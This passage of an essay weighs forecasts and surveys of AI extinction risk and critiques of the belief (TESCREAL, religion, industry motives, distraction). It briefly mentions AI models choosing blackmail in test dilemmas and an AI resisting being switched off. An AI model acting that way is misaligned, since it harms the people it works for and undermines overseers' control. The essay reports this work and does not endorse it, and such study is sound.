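Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until then, so the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer those predictions came. There is some evidence that people who do this well also make good short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they are better at predicting events decades away.

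Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. Catastrophe here means more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
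| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is low but not negligible. It is about one chance in 260, and five times their estimate for extinction by nuclear war. When the institute asked the superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave AI the largest share.

The superforecasters and the experts roughly agreed about whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe, which was RAND's subject, but disagreed much more about whether AI would cause one. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' medians imply 25 percent, although dividing one median by another is a rough method.

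Doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive explain only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

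For extinction by 2200, however, the medians were 3 percent and 7 percent. The superforecasters placed most of the danger after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI, so some of their doubt about extinction by 2100 was doubt that it would happen that soon. Rapid economic growth alone didn't worry them much more. They gave the same estimates, 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, when asked to suppose that world output had grown by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070.

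### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the discussion below the announcement, several participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments with teammates they knew only by username. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came.

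The two groups also differed in ways largely unrelated to expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The experts' median may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months debating existential risk.

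In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were.

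The second finding is hard to excuse, but the first has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is very powerful should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The superforecasters also had no stronger incentive than the experts to be right about 2100.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, examine their disagreement in detail. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

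Neither side had changed its views much. According to Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), which summarises a Vox article about the study, the two sides disagreed mainly about AI's long-term future and about who bears the burden of proof. In the tournament, too, the most and least worried participants had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators but differed enormously about extinction.

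This makes the dispute very hard to settle with evidence. A skeptic at 0.12 percent puts the odds against catastrophe at about 830 to 1, while someone at 20 percent puts them at 4 to 1. To reach 20 percent, the skeptic would have to see events about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If both sides expect the next few years to look much the same in either world, those years can't provide that evidence. The burden of proof matters so much because it determines the probability each side starts from.

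Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments from podcast interviews and sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causes and values. On existential risk, the speakers differed mostly about forecasts and causes, and values don't seem to divide them. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and both consider extinction unacceptable. Values and definitions mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions, because some doubted that comfort from a machine counts as a relationship.

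Speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, but less than a tenth of their factual ones. Two people can therefore argue about a forecast without noticing that they disagree about a mechanism neither has mentioned. Podcast guests also have no reason to answer an opponent who isn't there, so the method can show where stated arguments conflict but not whether a conversation would resolve the conflict. In the institute's small study, opponents did talk to each other, but this mostly didn't resolve their disagreements.

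### The Olympiad gold medal

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
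|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Both also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

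On each of the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the four results as independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Both groups' tendency to underestimate AI progress has also been more consistent than which group did better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests in which forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more.

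These errors matter for the superforecasters' extinction forecast because it depends on both how likely very powerful AI is and how likely such AI is to kill everyone. The test results are strong evidence that they underestimated the first. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. If AGI arrived around 2030, it would have seventy years to do harm before 2100, so their corrected forecast might lie between those two figures. That would be several times their original forecast and close to the experts' original 3 percent, but still far below Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years.

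The second judgement may need correcting too. Someone who failed to foresee what AI could do in mathematics by 2025 may also underestimate what it could do with a laboratory or a power grid. But some of the superforecasters' reasons concerned an AI's goals and its ability to reach people, which a mathematics Olympiad doesn't test. They pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the great effort needed to kill them.

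The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the short-term questions were more or less worried about the long-term risks, and found no relationship. This weakens the common argument that the superforecasters should be trusted about extinction because of their record, and equally weakens the argument that their mistakes about AI tests show the worried side is right.

A better test will come in 2030, because the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The institute now also surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and forecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's views on timing from the spring of 2026, so the institute no longer has to rely on opinions from before ChatGPT.

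### Asking thousands of researchers

Thirty AI experts are too few to represent the whole field. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the results of the 2024 survey. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, as Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander cites the survey mainly to show that researchers without ties to AI companies share the companies' fears. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that in the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question's wording.

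These figures cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and permanent disempowerment 9 percent would answer 10 percent, and so would one who gives extinction the full 10 percent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that nobody can tell how respondents divide their probability between the two. She adds that extinction's share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. The tournament asked about extinction separately, and its AI experts gave it a 3 percent chance.

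Wording can matter even more than this. For the tournament research, the institute asked members of the public about extinction in two ways. Those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave probabilities almost a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. This gap is a strong illustration of Steven Pinker's complaint that such numbers reflect moods. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that she knows of only one study that has found the effect. Her reply is persuasive for researchers who answered 10 or 50 percent, but less so for those who gave small numbers. The experiment could be repeated with AI researchers at little expense.

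In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked thousands of researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that the media and governments have exaggerated how important extinction is to the field.

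The two surveys are compatible. Every AI researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, if they thought widespread misinformation nearly certain. The 3 percent is also less of an outlier than it sounds, because no worry drew more than 11 percent, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The London survey is good evidence that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, but it gives little indication of how probable they think it is.

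### Who replies

Most people invited to these surveys don't answer. About 15 percent of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took it. If half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance of disaster, the survey recorded that opinion from only 7.5 percent of the people invited. Extending the result to everyone invited assumes that the other 85 percent hold similar views. The London team wrote to almost 100,000 authors and received 4,260 usable responses, or about 4 percent.

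Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed critics of AI Impacts and its connections with effective altruism. People worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. To limit this bias, AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation and paid respondents, typically $50. Of those who began the survey, 95 percent finished it. The best evidence against such bias comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so people with a strong interest in the subject didn't produce that result.

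Selection can greatly skew survey results when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the event began, the average answer was about 50 percent, compared with 16 percent among researchers in 2023. A probability of doom from a conference, an online poll or a company's staff is hard to interpret without knowing how the respondents came to be included.

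### Expertise in what?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. The alarm was understandable, since nobody should cross a bridge that engineers say has a 10 percent chance of collapsing. But engineers base such estimates on tests and past collapses, while AI researchers have no comparable record of extinctions. The field's median opinion also comes partly from people who say they have hardly thought about the question.

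Researchers change their minds quickly even about the timing of AI, which is much closer to their work. In 2022, they gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, they had moved that date to 2047. The thirteen-year change may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but it means the 2022 forecast was not a reliable guide.

Grace argues, more modestly, that her surveys refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, which used to be a common reason for dismissing the subject. She adds that they can help governments, which have to base their decisions on someone's guess. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This finding is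 better evidence of what the profession would support than of what will happen.

Counting worried researchers also overstates the evidence if they all rely on the same few arguments. A thousand people who independently found a flaw in a design are much more convincing than a thousand who read one essay about it. Counting skeptics has the same problem if they share a single reason for dismissing the danger.

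Many experts don't know the arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, a premise of the standard argument for extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) adds that the people least familiar with safety theory were also the least worried. Proponents can infer that skeptical experts haven't considered the case. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and an expert can understand why a coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off without knowing the term for it. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject and found only slightly higher estimates among those who had thought about it most. A survey could separate the two explanations by presenting the argument to a random half of its respondents before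 asking all of them for a probability.

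## Gebru, Torres and others: explaining the belief by its believers

Some critics ask why people believe the extinction argument rather than dispute its premises. They answer that the belief replaces religion, continues an old ideology, is profitable for AI companies, or distracts from harm that AI already does.

Any of these explanations could be true and the belief could still be correct. A man may think his house is on fire because he is anxious, and the house may still be burning. His anxiety matters only to someone who can't see the house and has to decide whether to trust him.

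Fisher and Severini cite research showing that the public understands AI poorly and relies on cues from prominent people. Governments also rely on these cues. Within two weeks of the 2023 extinction statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the world to take the developers' warnings seriously.

A warning is stronger evidence for a listener who depends on testimony if the speaker would be unlikely to give it in a safe world. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. An executive would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. His warning should raise her estimate from 10 to only about 11 percent. An academic with nothing to gain might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, and that warning should raise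 her estimate from 10 to about 33 percent. A motive can make a warning almost useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety, and it has no bearing on a premise that she can check for herself.

### Salvation and the end of the world

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The religious writers felt like strangers in this world, longed for a heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. The AI writers, frustrated by the limits of the body, looked forward to a virtual world where people would live as copies of their minds, with greater abilities and no need to die. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, found the same dream in Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

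The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and calls the whole outlook a secular religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the last judgment, and the freezing of dead bodies for later revival to resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and found that transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology, filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism too.

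The likeness to religion is strong in Kurzweil's case. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." But people who fear AI can reject his version as easily as skeptics can. Fisher and Severini list Nick Bostrom among the critics who have accused Kurzweil of arguing religiously.

The extinction argument fits the pattern less well. In the writings Geraci describes, believers go on to a better world, whereas in MIRI's argument everyone dies. *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (Johnson, 2026) replies that prophets of destruction also promise salvation, and that their fear of technology conceals a faith in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky does hope for a marvellous future if people ever learn to control superintelligence. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, but he later concluded that it would probably kill them.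 If he had believed in the singularity for comfort, he would have had good reason to keep his earlier view.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that the belief's likeness to religion is evidence against it, because beliefs of this kind have a poor record. The essay attributes the repeated failure of AI predictions to their religious background, and compares Toby Ord's warnings to those of evangelicals rather than climate scientists, though it grants that AI poses a real risk. *Memetic Judo #1* answers that nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so a record of failures was guaranteed.

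That answer is right, but a street preacher could use it equally well. A better test is to look at predictions whose outcomes people can live to check. Yudkowsky once wrongly predicted a singularity by 2025, while participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The theory that believers always exaggerate what AI will do explains only the first error.

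The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes a better complaint. In a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises, he calls the fear "Religion 2.0" and says it is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was nearly true when he gave the talk, years before ChatGPT. Since then, Anthropic has measured how often its models choose blackmail in fictional dilemmas and which kinds of training reduce it. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can now test parts of the claim that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones.

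### The seven movements in TESCREAL

Torres developed the ideological explanation with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased algorithms. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they recall setting out to write about the influence of eugenics on AI and repeatedly having to stop to explain which movements each person belonged to. Bostrom alone had links to nearly all of them, so they combined the movements' names into an acronym, TESCREAL.

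Their 2024 paper argues that these movements made artificial general intelligence a goal of the AI industry. The evidence in the table comes from Globaia's digest of the paper.

| | Movement | Central idea | Evidence that Gebru and Torres offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should take people beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society |
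| E | Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | In 1996, leading members ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list |
| S | Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should help it along | Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes less intelligent people having more children |
| C | Cosmism | People should merge with machines and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel, its main modern advocate, co-wrote the first book on artificial general intelligence |
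| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Leading members cite Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ, with approval |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people that gave points only for an IQ above 120 |
| L | Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom estimates that 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the future |

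Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to control who had children. The second began with genetic engineering in the 1970s and aims to change individuals directly. Torres counts transhumanism as part of this second wave, though transhumanists stress that people would choose the changes for themselves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, concludes that the old racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI. It argues that they talk of safety while their systems harm marginalised groups. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the promised utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people.

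Torres still takes the risk of extinction seriously. They told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the race to AGI, machines push humanity aside and eliminate it. Torres criticizes the people who want to build AGI, including those who say they want to build it safely.

The thesis has good support as an account of how the industry began. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that the account is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many parts of AI's history that don't fit. Torres answers that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous and powerful.

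But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression, which statisticians still use. The fear of AI also has other sources. I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion more than twenty years before the Extropians organised, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried after long careers in neural networks.

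The connection to eugenics would matter to whether the belief is true if it had introduced a particular mistake, most likely the habit of treating intelligence as a single quantity by which everyone can be ranked. Steven Pinker attacks the same habit without mentioning eugenics, and whether his argument succeeds depends on evidence about minds and machines. Scott Alexander's reply to Pinker showed that the case for superhuman AI doesn't require ranking intelligence on a single scale.

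Longtermism would matter similarly if the fear of AI depended on counting future people. With 10⁵⁸ of them at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save a billion billion lives on average, so even a tiny risk would outweigh everything else. Gebru heard reasoning like this from an acquaintance more than a decade ago and thought it ridiculous.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan says that people who worry about AI mostly think the danger is likely and close. Timothy Gowers's arithmetic supports this reply, since even a small chance of extinction means an expected loss of millions of people alive today. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts.

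Brennan grants that the label has some use. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, and an outsider to Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that insiders have stopped seeing. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, for example, both think that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Yet Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. If the same ideology produces both opinions, it can't explain why someone holds one and not the other.

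The paper also makes an argument that does not depend on the history of anyone's ideas. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test one with no defined purpose. This is a serious objection to promises of "safe AGI", but it does not support skepticism about extinction, because a system that nobody can properly test may be dangerous.

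### Who gains from the warnings?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the oldest cynical explanation for the belief in AI-driven extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims of Coxon and Evan Hubinger came from. He presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Ball thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the supposed danger flatters these men. He thinks the reply should address the framing, especially who counts as an expert, more than the probabilities.

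Others describe the motive more concretely. A company that says its product could kill everyone is also saying the product is extremely powerful. Andreessen, as Fisher and Severini quote him, accuses some chief executives of wanting rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists further benefits, such as easier recruitment and more investment, and points out that companies get them whether or not the worry is valid.

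Alexander answered these charges in October 2026. He argues that researchers outside the companies worry as much as those inside, and that the companies' leaders voiced the fear before they had companies. He also thinks such plots would be incredibly stupid.

Alexander has good evidence that outsiders worry about AI, but it doesn't quite show that they worry as much as insiders. Part of it is AI Impacts' survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. Their widespread worry rules out the idea that only people with something to sell are afraid, but the survey doesn't compare outsiders with insiders. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio belonged to a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he resigned to speak freely.

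Hinton's resignation helps Alexander's case in another way, because he was no longer drawing a salary from Google when he gave his warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which he expected could cost him $2 million in shares. A person who risks that much money to give a warning is very probably sincere.

Alexander's evidence about timing is even stronger. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried publicly about a race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley told the *New Yorker*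 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

Amodei's belief came before his business, so profit can't have caused it. Profit may still explain why the belief became so prominent. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to start AI companies, investors choose which of them to fund, and the public hears most from those who succeed. None of this requires anyone to lie. Part of Ball's complaint therefore stands, since the industry does influence whom the public hears, but this doesn't support the claim that the industry invented the story. Ball himself traces the warnings back to Bostrom's 2014 book and to Stephen Hawking, and neither man sold AI.

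Amodei's words in 2013 show that he means what he says, so a listener should discount his warning less, even though his sincerity doesn't show that he was right.

Companies also gain from hopeful claims about AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how the industry presents building AGI as a moral duty. It quotes Andreessen's claim that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" by those who slow it down. Investors can profit from fear or from hope, so a claim's profitability is weak evidence about whether either is justified.

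### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly response, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions agree, and say that the focus on extinction takes money and attention from the people whom AI hurts now. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) also records a suspicion that the rich worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

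Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
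| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

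The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In Study 1, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In every group of Study 3, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

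In Study 2, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough for three or four to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't recur in the larger Study 3, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference easily explained by chance.

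The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is very different from living through years of coverage, and the critics are mainly concerned with budgets, laws and researchers' careers, which the experiments didn't measure.

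Fear of extinction could increase or reduce the attention given to present harms. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If fear of extinction raises the total to 150 hours and extinction takes up 40 of them, present harms gain ten hours. If the total stays at 100, they lose 40. Researchers could settle the question by comparing parliamentary agendas and grant records from before and after 2023.

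The complaint about distraction depends on how likely extinction is, though it seems to avoid that question. Even if talk of extinction were proven to be a distraction, that would be a reason to talk about it less only if extinction were unlikely. People who think it likely compare work on bias alone to rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* says that the two camps' main difference is arguably over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this drives their quarrels over money and urgency.

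### Money behind the backlash

Skeptics have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston studied the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged right after the resignation.

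Johnston attributes much of the surge to overlapping groups with ties to the AI industry and the White House. He names the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he says funds some of the advocacy. Around the same time, President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, some of them on the left, and acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are well funded.

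The account of a connected campaign rests on Johnston's analysis alone. Religion News Service separately confirms one small part of it, that Andreessen, a leading AI investor, publicly attacks safety advocates. In April 2026, after a man who feared extinction allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's gate, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" share responsibility for their followers' violence. The post doesn't show that he paid anyone else to express this view.

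The timing doesn't prove coordination either. Coxon's post was the biggest AI story of the year, so sincere critics would have written more that week too. Johnston searched for hostile posts, so the results can't show what share of all the skepticism came from people with money at stake. A fairer test would run the same searches on both sides and compare how many of the busiest accounts had financial ties.

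The safety side would not pass that test. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have funded much of the movement, and Anthropic started with money from backers close to effective altruism. But Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his Anthropic shares should discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason.

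Listeners who can't judge the arguments do better to look for people who lose something by stating their opinions, or at least gain nothing from the industry. Kokotajlo and Gary Marcus are two examples. Marcus tells people not to fear extinction by 2030, but he also says that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves, a view the industry would be unlikely to pay him to promote. He and Kokotajlo still disagree about the danger, and company money doesn't explain their disagreement.
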